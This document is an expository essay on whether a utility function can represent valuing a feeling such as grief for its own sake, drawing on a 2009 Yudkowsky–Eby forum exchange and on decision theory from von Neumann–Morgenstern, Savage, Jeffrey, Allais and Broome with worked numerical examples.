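# Valuing a feeling for its own sake: terminal and instrumental values in utility functions

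## The question and the formal terms it needs

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values only because they expect it to lead to something else they value. Most people value money instrumentally and their children's lives terminally. Feelings are harder to classify. Many people would not want to feel nothing when a friend died, and some of them insist that this is not because of any good the grief would do. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs, preferences and choices are related, represents what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Philosophers, economists and decision theorists disagree about whether such a function can represent the wish to grieve, and about what form it would have to take.

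### An exchange in 2009

The problem came up in compact form on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. On 12 March 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the forum's founder, published *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, an essay about what one could teach people about clear thinking without mentioning religion. In the comments, people began to discuss whether being unhappy that religion exists does anyone any good. P. J. Eby, a self-help writer and speaker, argued that a person can want things to be different without being unhappy about how they are. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant he shouldn't be unhappy when people die. He knew that he could train himself to feel this unhappiness less, and he chose not to.

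Eby asked whether the unhappiness was useful, how long it should last, and what bad thing would happen without it. Yudkowsky answered that he was unhappy under certain conditions "as a terminal value", and not because he expected any particular consequences from it. He added that it might be oversimplifying to say that his utility function directly encoded the value, covering both the badness of deaths and his being a person who feels bad about them, because this was "a structurally complicated aspect of morality". Just as he thought music has no value without a listener, he thought he would be less valuable if he did not feel bad about people dying. He also supposed that, if he knew a few more things, he could build an AI that acted to prevent deaths without feeling bad about them. He would try not to make that AI sentient, because he thought a sentient citizen should feel bad about deaths.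 He therefore valued grief for something other than its help in keeping people alive.

Eby suspected that the value came from a forgotten expectation. Yudkowsky replied that his present self, not some future one, objected to losing the feeling, and neither changed the other's view much.

Their exchange raises three questions. Can a utility function give an attitude (a mental state about something, such as grief at a death) its own term, instead of counting only its effects? Can anyone separate the value they put on the feeling itself from the value of its expected effects? And if grief is worth having only when there is something to grieve at, can a single function represent that conditional value? Yudkowsky was confident about separating the two values but unsure about encoding the feeling's value in a utility function. The formal terms he had in mind help explain why someone might be sure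 of one and not the other.

### Outcomes, actions and expected utility

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) first defines the distinction between means and ends in ordinary English, but soon gives the definition up. Someone whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin only because they expect it to cure her. If they expected it to kill her, they would fight to keep it away from her. Their wish that she live is not conditional in this way. But they would not save her if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. It seems to follow that even her life was desirable only on condition of its consequences, which is plainly not what anyone means.

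So he turned to a minimal model of a decision. It has four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, or withhold it;
- a utility function U, which maps each outcome to a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function P, which maps each action to a probability for every outcome.

The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

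EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

| Action | P(she lives) | P(she dies) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9 |
| Withhold penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3 |

The agent gives the penicillin. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

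When there are only two outcomes, 0 and 1 are chosen for convenience, but with three or more, the numbers in between show how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities. If they are indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. That makes Bangkok 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, and either set of numbers will do. The numbers don't measure pleasure, and they can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's.

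The black hole example is no longer a problem, because each outcome in the minimal model is a complete description of how things turn out and doesn't lead to further outcomes. "She recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome, and the agent can give it a utility of, say, −1000 while still valuing her life for its own sake. One terminal value can outweigh another, so if someone would give up grieving because the grief was about to kill them, that doesn't show that they want grief for its effects.

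In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory, the description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. If lemonade is better on a hot day, "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". By the same standard, a person who cares whether they grieve has to treat "my friend dies and I grieve" and "my friend dies and I feel nothing" as different outcomes.

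### Where instrumental value comes from

The minimal model contains no instrumental values. It goes directly from giving penicillin to an outcome, leaving out the drug in the blood and the dying bacteria. In Yudkowsky's example of throwing a rock to knock an apple off a branch, the throw is the action, the apple on the ground is the outcome, and the model leaves out the rock's flight.

Instrumental values reappear when we ask how an agent works out the conditional probabilities. It needs a causal network, a map of which events lead to which. Suppose some state B tends to lead to C however the agent brings B about. An agent who wants C can then plan in two steps, first finding a B that leads to C and then an action that leads to B. B has instrumental value because of its place in the network. C may have its own term in the utility function, or it may be another step towards something else.

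On this account, instrumental value is a shortcut in calculation, and it holds only where the causal regularity holds. A person who wants chocolate from the supermarket wants to drive there, so wants to get into the car, so wants the car keys. If the person hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, all these instrumental wants lapse. The person also wouldn't get into the car by tearing off its door with a steam shovel, because they wanted to be in a car they could drive.

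For the same reason, instrumental values change when beliefs change. Suppose the agent in the penicillin example comes to believe that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, so that the two rows of probabilities swap while the utilities stay the same. Giving the drug now has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so the agent withholds the drug, even though what it ultimately cares about hasn't changed.

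This is why Eby's questions matter. The model distinguishes sharply between two men who want to grieve. One wants to because he believes that people who grieve take better care of the living. If that is his only reason and he becomes convinced that it is false, he should stop wanting to grieve. The other, whose desire to grieve is terminal, could accept the same evidence and want to grieve as much as before.

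The distinction between terminal and instrumental values is much less clear in people. Yudkowsky concedes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different sorts of belief, and someone who wants to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that they want it for the sake of lives and happiness. He describes finding out what one's values are, and where they came from, as error-prone archaeology. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a reference page maintained by AI safety researchers, goes further, stating that it is not known whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. That doubt bears on Yudkowsky's confidence in 2009, because he could be right that the two are distinct in principle and still be wrong about which of them his grief was.

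A thing can also have both sorts of value, as Yudkowsky points out in another 2007 post, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He adds that an effect of an action need not be the reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values being rid of the pain, but that need not be his most important reason for taking it. In formal terms, grief could have its own term in the utility function and also be upstream of other good things in the causal network. So evidence that grief does some good would not show that anyone wants it only for that good.

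More recent work tries to make the link between causal networks and reasons exact. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines which specific outcomes give an agent in a causal model its reasons for choosing as it does. An earlier notion of intention identified only the variables the agent meant to influence. Such definitions matter because an action usually has many foreseeable effects, and the agent may have acted for only a few of them. A mother who saves her son can expect to feel relieved, but that doesn't mean she saved him for the relief. An old argument in philosophy depends on whether she did.

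### The mother and the type error

In Yudkowsky's account, a philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother who seems to care about her son's welfare really wants to believe that he is well, since the belief makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother may push her son out of the path of a truck and die doing it, which will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision.

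Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher has made a type error. In a programming language with strict types, a program cannot use a value of one type where it needs another unless someone has written a rule for converting them. The philosopher first made a claim about utilities, that the mother's depend only on her own states of mind. If so, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which she felt the same, whatever became of her son. The reply about the importance of the decision concerns the expected utility of her action. Any agent who chooses by the rule picks the action with the highest expected utility, even one who cares only about stamps, so the reply doesn't show which outcomes the mother wants. Writing utilities and expected utilities as real numbers doesn't make them the same type, any more than it does for wind speed and temperature.

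The mother also has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but it does not follow that she wants the state of mind of imagining it. Her thought represents a living boy, and if she acts on it successfully, her son will be alive. She would be aiming at her own belief only if her utility function gave its high number to "I believe that my son is alive", and in that case being deceived would satisfy her preference equally well.

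This refutes a bad argument for egoism, the thesis that people ultimately seek only their own good, but it does not refute egoism itself. An egoist can include feelings in the outcomes from the start and say that the mother prefers a moment of devotion followed by death to decades of guilt. That claim contains no type error. It is a hypothesis about her utility function, and it may be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* recounts a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while arguing that everyone is selfish, stopped to rescue some drowning piglets. When his companion pointed out the inconsistency, Lincoln said that he had done it for his own peace of mind, which is coherent as a report of his motive.

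The barrier between the two types is also a feature of the formalism. Savage's theory has it, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, published in 1965, does not. Jeffrey treats actions and results alike as propositions, and uses one measure, desirability, for all of them:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here the pᵢ are the different ways in which p could be true, and they need not be final outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves no distinction between desirability and expected desirability. A follower of Jeffrey therefore could not accuse the philosopher of a type error. They could still object that pushing the boy clear is highly desirable because he survives in most of the ways it could turn out, and that the mother does not also want the desirability number itself.

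### Wanting a feeling and wanting what it is about

Philosophers made this point long before anyone put it in terms of types. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, draws it from the sermons that Joseph Butler, an English bishop, published in 1726. Every desire has a subject, the person who has it, and an object, the thing desired. The egoist starts from the truism that all my desires are mine and wrongly concludes that they are all about me.

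The word "satisfaction" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, while a person is satisfied when they feel pleased, and either can happen without the other. People win fame and find it empty, and they pursue aims that they do not expect to live to see achieved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Bernard Williams, of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral. He might provide for it in his will, still wanting it to happen even though he would have no prospect of enjoying it.

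Butler argued that pleasure usually depends on a prior desire for something other than pleasure. People enjoy eating food and not swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its discussion of egoism that egoists can accept that a person must want particular things, such as playing hockey, and still hold that getting them is part of the person's own welfare. So Butler's argument allows for desires about other people but doesn't prove that anyone has them.

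The wish to grieve fits awkwardly into this debate. In one sense it is about oneself, because its object is a state of the person's own mind. But grief hurts, so a person who wants to be capable of it is not trying to feel good. They want their friend to live and, if the friend dies, they want to grieve. Someone who cared only about feeling good would not have the second wish, and someone who cared only about the friend's survival might not have it either.

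*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* illustrates the same structure with a pleasant feeling. The futurist Greg Stock had told Yudkowsky that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery better than discovery itself does. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, because he wanted to feel joy in something he had really discovered. Yet he would not value a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody would ever see them. He thought full value requires both the thing and someone's experience of it.

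### What a representation theorem shows about motives

It may seem that decision theorists have already answered the question about encoding, because they have proved that anyone with coherent preferences has a utility function. The best-known result is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Take an agent who has preferences over lotteries, and suppose that the preferences meet four conditions:

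- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them.

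Then there is a utility function, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Savage later proved a similar theorem that derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

These theorems derive numbers that fit an agent's preferences, but they do not show that the agent calculates anything. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, says that rational agents behave as if they maximised expected utility but need not do so explicitly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that an agent could meet Savage's conditions while having beliefs and desires quite unlike the probabilities and utilities the theorem yields. But they think the best explanation of coherent preferences is that the agent has roughly those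 beliefs and desires.

That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address what is in dispute about grief. Two men might both prefer "she dies and I grieve" to "she dies and I feel nothing", one because he wants the grief for itself and the other because he thinks it will keep him close to his family. If the model describes the outcomes in no more detail than those two phrases, the same utility function may fit both men perfectly, even though only the first has a terminal value for grief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that expected utility theory can't describe an agent's reasons for their preferences. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a richer framework, in which preferences depend on the properties that the agent sees in each option. A description of the two men in that framework would have to specify whether each is moved by the grief or by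 the closeness to his family.

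## The view that a feeling is one more feature of the outcome

On the simplest view, the man who wants grief for its own sake has an ordinary utility function that includes grief. His grief would be an event in the world, just as his friend's death would be. A complete description of an outcome therefore includes what each person feels, and a utility function can assign value to those feelings. Direct encoding means giving an attitude its own term in the utility function in this way.

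The axioms of expected utility theory allow a feeling to count as a feature of the outcome. They constrain how preferences relate to one another, but they do not restrict preferences to money, health or other things outside the mind. Steele and Stefánsson make a similar point about moral rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The description of an outcome can record that an act involved lying, and whether the agent or someone else lied. In the same way, it can record that I grieve, and not only that somebody does. Yudkowsky would need that distinction, because he wanted to be someone who grieves, not to increase the total grief in the world.

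The effects of grief are also features of the outcome. If grieving keeps a family close, that closeness has its own term in the utility function. The grief term then represents only how much the agent values grief when every other feature stays the same.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that only two features matter to an agent. D is 1 if a friend dies and 0 if the friend lives. G is 1 if the agent grieves and 0 if not. The agent's utility function is

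U = −100D − 5G + 8DG

The first term is the badness of the death, and the second is the pain of grieving. The third is an interaction term, whose size depends on two features occurring together. DG equals 1 only when the friend dies and the agent grieves.

| | No grief (G = 0) | Grief (G = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend lives (D = 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Friend dies (D = 1) | −100 | −100 − 5 + 8 = −97 |

The agent prefers to grieve if the friend has died (−97 rather than −100) and not to grieve if the friend is alive (0 rather than −5). Someone who mourns because of a mistaken report is in the −5 cell. The agent still wants the friend to live far more than anything else, and would not give up the friend's life for the chance to mourn.

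No function of the form aD + bG can represent these preferences, because grief adds the same amount, b, whether or not anyone has died. Preferring grief when someone has died requires b to be positive, and preferring no grief otherwise requires b to be negative. Any function that adds a score for the death to a separate score for the grief, f(D) + g(G), has the same problem, since the first preference requires g(1) > g(0) and the second requires g(1) < g(0). So every utility function that fits this agent has an interaction term, whatever scale it uses.

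Yudkowsky's remark about music has the same structure. If music has value only when someone hears it, its value is a product of two features, the playing and the listening. Grief is slightly more complicated because the death and the pain also count separately. This may be part of what he meant when he called the matter structurally complicated, but this kind of structure takes only one extra term to write down.

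With these numbers, the agent is indifferent between the friend's death with grief, for certain, and a lottery with a 97% chance that the friend dies and the agent doesn't grieve and a 3% chance that the friend lives and nobody grieves. Grieving at the death is therefore worth as much to the agent as a 3% chance of saving the friend. Some people would find that too much, and theories that use a rule to derive an attitude's value from its object limit how large such a term can be.

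The function also applies when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent hears that the friend has died, thinks the report is true with probability p, and has a drug that would prevent any grief. Grieving raises utility by 3 if the report is true and lowers it by 5 if it is false, so the expected gain from grieving is 3p − 5(1 − p), or 8p − 5. This is positive only when p is more than 5/8, so the agent should take the drug if p is 0.5 and refuse it if p is 0.7. Here the agent's beliefs count only as probabilities, though some economists let utility itself depend on what a person believes or expects.

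The interaction doesn't break the axiom of Independence, which lets an agent ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. That axiom concerns outcomes that exclude one another, such as the possible prizes of a single lottery. The death and the grief are features of the same outcome, and the axiom doesn't restrict how such features interact.

### Grief at a death that did not happen

A more serious difficulty arises in Savage's theory. The theory divides a decision into states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, and outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes. Suppose the friend has a 10% chance of dying, and the agent must decide now whether to take a drug that would permanently remove the capacity for grief.

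| Act | Friend dies (0.1) | Friend lives (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the drug | death with grief, −97 | life without grief, 0 | −9.7 |
| Take the drug | death without grief, −100 | life without grief, 0 | −10 |

The agent's refusal of the drug poses no problem so far, but Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes. The philosopher John Broome named this requirement the Rectangular Field Assumption. With two states and four outcomes, there are sixteen such functions. Twelve of them make no sense, because they assign an outcome where the friend dies to the state where the friend lives, or the reverse. For example, one assigns "my friend dies and I grieve" to both states.

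Leaving the death out of the outcomes, since the states already record it, would avoid this problem but violate another of Savage's axioms, State Neutrality. The outcomes would then be just "I grieve" and "I feel nothing", and State Neutrality requires the agent to rank them in the same order in every state. An agent who values grief only at real deaths ranks grief above no grief when the death is real and below it when it isn't. Steele and Stefánsson describe this as a tension within Savage's framework, because adding detail to outcomes makes State Neutrality more plausible but makes it less plausible that every outcome could occur in every state.

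Savage needed the strange acts for his method of measurement. He ranked outcomes by asking the agent to compare acts that each yield a single outcome in every state. To find out which of two events the agent thinks more likely, he asked which one the agent would rather have a good outcome depend on. Both steps require that any outcome can be paired with any state.

In his defence, *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) reports his view that a fully rational agent could compare any two decisions, even purely hypothetical ones, and adds that extra options need not change the agent's original preferences. That is reasonable for options that happen never to come up, but less convincing for contradictory ones. For example, a person cannot weigh ten pounds against grief at the actual death of a friend who is alive.

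Later theorists have tried to weaken or drop the assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Bradley obtained a similar result without it by adding structure to the set of options, and Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the whole theorem needs only two acts that each yield the same outcome in every state. Even those two acts would be impossible in the grief example, because every outcome includes whether the friend is alive.

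None of this makes the four-outcome function incoherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can still produce it, because their lotteries assign probabilities directly to outcomes and do not mention states. But the theorem takes those probabilities as given, so they have to come from another source. Because of Savage's difficulty, we may not be able to infer both what the agent believes and how much they value grief from their preferences alone.

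### Jeffrey's propositions and what they cost

Jeffrey's theory removes the impossible acts because it treats "my friend dies", "I grieve" and "I take the drug" all as propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an Alignment Forum essay on how to model agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives two main advantages of the theory. One is that it treats propositions about the agent's own choices and beliefs in the same way as propositions about the weather. The other is that the agent ranks only what they think possible, which excludes the proposition that a friend is both alive and dead and the agent grieves at the death.

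A numerical example shows how the theory handles grief. Suppose the probability is 0.48 that the friend lives and the agent doesn't grieve, 0.12 that the friend lives and the agent grieves anyway, 0.2 that the friend dies and the agent grieves, and 0.2 that the friend dies and the agent doesn't. The desirability of "I grieve" is −62.5, the average of −5 (the friend lives) and −97 (the friend dies), weighted by how likely each is if the agent grieves. The desirability of "I do not grieve" is about −29.4. So the agent would be sorry to learn that they were going to grieve, because it would suggest that their friend was going to die. The agent prefers grieving only when the friend's death is held constant, since grieving then has a desirability of −97 and not grieving has −100. People who disagree about whether they want to grieve may be answering different questions, one about learning that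 they will grieve and the other about grieving if their friend dies.

This doesn't mean the agent should avoid grief to avoid the bad news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates Jeffrey's framework from the decision rules that can be added to it. Evidential decision theory selects the act with the highest desirability, whereas causal decision theory evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent intervened to make it true. Suppressing grief would not make the friend any safer, so a causal decision theorist would ignore the correlation between grief and the bad news.

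The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's main theorem in the 1960s. It assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity, along with two less familiar conditions. Averaging requires that "p or q", where p and q exclude each other, is never better than both or worse than both. Impartiality is a test for whether two propositions are equally probable, and Jeffrey defended it by admitting that "the axiom is there because we need it". An agent who meets all the conditions has a probability function and a desirability function that fit their preferences. The drawback is that many such pairs usually fit, and they can differ on which of two events is more likely.

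The grief example has a second pair of this kind, found by multiplying each outcome's probability by k and dividing its desirability by k, where k = 0.6 − 0.01 × the original desirability.

| Outcome | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, no grief | 0.48 | 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Lives, grief | 0.12 | −5 | 0.078 | −7.7 |
| Dies, grief | 0.20 | −97 | 0.314 | −61.8 |
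| Dies, no grief | 0.20 | −100 | 0.320 | −62.5 |

Any proposition built from these outcomes that had desirability x now has desirability x / (0.6 − 0.01x). This increases with x, so every preference stays the same. But the friend, who will probably live on the first set of numbers, has a 63% chance of dying on the second. Needless grief also goes from 5% as bad as a death without grief to 12% as bad.

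These differences affect how much the agent values grief, but the agent still prefers grief to no grief after a death and no grief to grief otherwise. This reversal is part of the preferences themselves, so every pair of functions that fits them includes it, along with the interaction term. Following Jeffrey therefore loses little for a defender of direct encoding who only wants to show that the value has a place in the function.

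Anyone who wants exact sizes needs more information, and Steele and Stefánsson describe two ways to supply it. James Joyce adds conditions on the agent's judgements about which events are more likely, and Bradley adds conditional propositions to the things the agent ranks. Both methods give a single probability function and fix desirability apart from its zero and unit. Economists have mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps because they prefer to infer beliefs from choices, but Joyce thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine what a person believes. His position is attractive for grief, since we can ask the agent how likely they think the death is.

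### If any behaviour fits some utility function

Direct encoding relies on describing outcomes as finely as the agent's concerns require. But if outcomes may be described in any way at all, a utility function can be found for any behaviour. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) raises this problem against attempts to predict how advanced AI systems would behave from the claim that they would act as if maximising expected utility. It imagines an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent is three pence poorer, and its preferences seem circular. But it may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3, in which case it has maximised its utility throughout. More generally, one can always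 assign positive utility to whatever the agent in fact does and zero to everything else.

If so, finding a utility function that includes grief is no achievement, since one could also find a function for someone who grieves only on Tuesdays. Steele and Stefánsson mention two responses. One is to accept the conclusion and treat expected utility theory as a way to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires. On this view, the theory cannot show that anyone is irrational. The other is to look for limits on how finely one may divide outcomes.

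Decision theorists have fought over this mostly in connection with another feeling, regret. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais set out two choices, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, give in millions of francs. The first is between 100 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. Many people take the certain 100 in the first and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. The first choice implies that

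0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function over money alone allows both.

A common reply is that a person who turned down a certain fortune and got nothing would feel regret, so "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing". This is direct encoding again, and the arithmetic works. Suppose 0, 100 and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and nothing with regret has a utility of −2. In the first choice, the certain 100 million is worth 1 and the lottery is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99. In the second, the options are worth 0.11 and 0.12, so both popular choices maximise expected utility.

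Baccelli and Mongin object that the redescription is incomplete, since people who play safe may also feel regret if it turns out that they would have won 500. They add that it saves the axiom only by making it irrelevant, because the two choices no longer share the outcomes that the axiom compares. They also found that the developed theories of regret and disappointment can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic to redescribing outcomes, and would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and look for constraints on the utility function.

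Grief has a stronger claim than regret to count as a feature of the outcome. Theorists added regret to the outcomes in Allais's problem to explain away a conflict with an axiom, and people who make the popular choices may not have been thinking of it. In the 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky said the feeling was what he cared about. Other people can also often tell whether a man is grieving without first working out his utility function from his choices. Still, a general theory needs a principle that includes grief and excludes "an apple at time 3".

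### Broome's principle and its price

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that two outcomes are distinct if and only if the difference between them could rationally support a preference. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument around Broome's character Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He denies that these preferences are circular. He says that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, so it is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have visited Rome.

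With four outcomes instead of three, the circle disappears. But if people could always split outcomes like this, any circle would disappear and no preferences could violate transitivity. On Broome's principle, Maurice may split the outcome only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one version to the other. Broome also considered a rule with much the same effect. It permits any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when they have no good reason to prefer one.

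Grief easily satisfies the first rule. Its pain is a reason to care whether one grieves, so even someone who sees no value in grief has to treat "my friend dies and I grieve" and "my friend dies and I feel nothing" as different outcomes. That does not justify preferring the first. A critic could accept the distinction and maintain that the pain makes it rational only to prefer feeling nothing. To answer the critic, one has to argue that grief at a death is worth having, or that the death merits it, and neither claim follows from axioms about the consistency of preferences.

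Many decision theorists are moderate Humeans. They follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, and they criticise only combinations of preferences that don't fit together. But Broome's principle requires judgements about single preferences. He took this to show that the moderate position is unstable, and that its supporters must either let rationality permit any pattern of practical preferences or stop being Humeans. If someone in Yudkowsky's position accepts the principle, wanting something for its own sake is no longer enough to justify including it in the utility function, because they must also ask whether the want is reasonable.

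Mamou thinks a moderate Humean can escape this difficulty. In his view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the agent, and we would need a separate theory to judge whether that description is legitimate.

James Dreier proposed a less demanding test, which asks whether the agent cares about the difference. Maurice passes if he minds turning down the mountain, and fails if he just had not noticed that his preferences were circular. But applying the test requires asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home after turning down Rome, a choice that nobody could offer him. Mamou objects that the answers can mislead. He imagines a Mauricette who makes the same circular choices because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices make sense, but the question used to defend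 Maurice's choices would not show this.

A person can compare grieving with not grieving at the same death, so the case of grief doesn't require answering an impossible question. A drug like the one in the example would make it a practical choice. Baccelli and Mongin favour Dreier's approach over Broome's, although they warn that it is often hard to establish what distinctions an agent draws. They also agree with Dreier that a preference we could make sense of may not be the one that moved the agent. For instance, a man may grieve out of habit even if it would be rational to want to grieve.

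Either restriction gives the four-outcome function some content. This fits Bales's conclusion that a claim about maximising utility becomes informative once something limits the utility functions an agent might have. If only D and G count, and the numbers are fixed, the agent must refuse the drug when 70% sure of the death and take it when 50% sure, so someone who does the reverse does not have this utility function. But a man might make exactly the same choices as this agent because he thinks that mourning a real death would bring his family closer and that mourning a false report would only distress him.

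## The view that the feeling is wanted for its effects

A man who mourns to keep his family close knows what he hopes to get from mourning. Eby thought that Yudkowsky also wanted unhappiness for its effects, but had lost track of what they were. Eby based this on a theory of what unhappiness does and on his experience with the people he coached.

### Unhappiness as an alarm

Eby divided human motivation into a "gain brain", which moves an animal towards things it wants, and a "pain brain", which moves it away from things it doesn't. He said a mind could in theory manage with a single utility function, but animals have two systems for historical reasons, since chasing something calls for different behaviour from being chased. On this account, unhappiness means that the pain brain is active, not just that happiness is missing. People in that state feel stress and urgency, think less deeply,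 and become less creative and less willing to take risks. These changes might save someone running from a predator, but Eby thought them ruinous the rest of the time, because the nervous system hardly distinguishes a danger twenty years away from one twenty seconds away.

Eby didn't mind being unhappy briefly, as a signal that something was wrong, and he expected to grieve for people who were important to him. But he saw no point in staying unhappy once he had noticed the signal, and he meant to get over his grief as quickly as he could. When Yudkowsky didn't say how long his own unhappiness should last, Eby took the vagueness as a sign that Yudkowsky was rationalising.

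He also had an explanation for why people misunderstand their own values. He thought humans are born with only a handful of negative values, derive others from these, forget how they did it, and later invent justifications. For example, a child whose parents scold it for laughing at a funeral might come to dread seeming callous, and as an adult remember only the dread.

Eby guessed that the idea of not being unhappy about deaths made Yudkowsky unhappy. He predicted that if Yudkowsky asked himself what would happen without the feeling, he would answer something like "I would be a bad person", and would find that this answer came from memories of particular experiences he had given too much weight. Eby thought such motives also affect behaviour. In his experience, people who do good to avoid being bad are less warm and generous to those around them than people who do it for the good it brings.

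### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed that it repelled him to imagine a version of himself who felt no pain when his friends, his family or a stranger in another country died. But he saw nothing irrational in this, and he denied that it came from any particular emotional experience. He could also say exactly what would happen if he stopped being unhappy. He would live happily ever after, but he didn't find that the most appealing prospect he could imagine.

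He once thought that only a Luddite would oppose abolishing all suffering. He changed his mind when he realised that he didn't want to lose his own capacity to suffer, and that he wouldn't be such a bad person for doing what he wanted instead of what he felt vaguely obliged to want. If he remembered this correctly, he had felt pushed by a sense of duty to give up his unhappiness, which is the reverse of Eby's diagnosis.

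Yudkowsky asked what would convince Eby that the thing itself repelled him, and not some consequence of it. Eby said he would need a listing of the relevant code in Yudkowsky's brain. The closest substitute he knew was to examine formative experiences, because putting them in a new context was the fastest way he had found to change people's reactions. Anna Salamon, another commenter, suspected that Eby was attributing to Yudkowsky a mistake he was used to seeing in others. Eby replied that he had asked questions whose answers could have counted against his theory. That is a fair standard, but the signs he relied on don't meet it very well, because someone who wanted to grieve for its own sake might also defend the wish strongly and have no particular number of weeks in mind.

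Yudkowsky's answer, "I would be a bad person", supports Eby's view less than Eby supposed. It describes an effect if it means that other people would shun Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky thought he would be less valuable without the feeling, just as a house is worse without one of its walls. On this reading, he was restating the value and had no forgotten consequence to find.

### Three senses of "terminal"

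Eby and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used "terminal" differently. Eby realised during the exchange that he meant what is built into a human rather than learned, while Yudkowsky meant what a person now wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky distinguished conditioned dislike from conditional dislike, since training can produce a dislike that no longer depends on expecting any particular result. He also thought that people can train their terminal values and be moved by arguments about them, which would make little sense if those values had to be inborn.

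A value could also be called terminal in a third sense, if the justification for having it doesn't depend on the good it does.

A value can be terminal in one of these senses and not in another. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano may now play for the love of it. She learned the value, but it is terminal in Yudkowsky's sense. A man may keep his promises without thinking about the results, and a philosopher may hold that his attitude is good only because promises let people rely on each other. On that view, the man's value is terminal in Yudkowsky's sense, but its justification is instrumental. A utility function represents only what the agent wants now. The function −100D − 5G + 8DG doesn't show where the 8 came from or whether the agent ought to have it.

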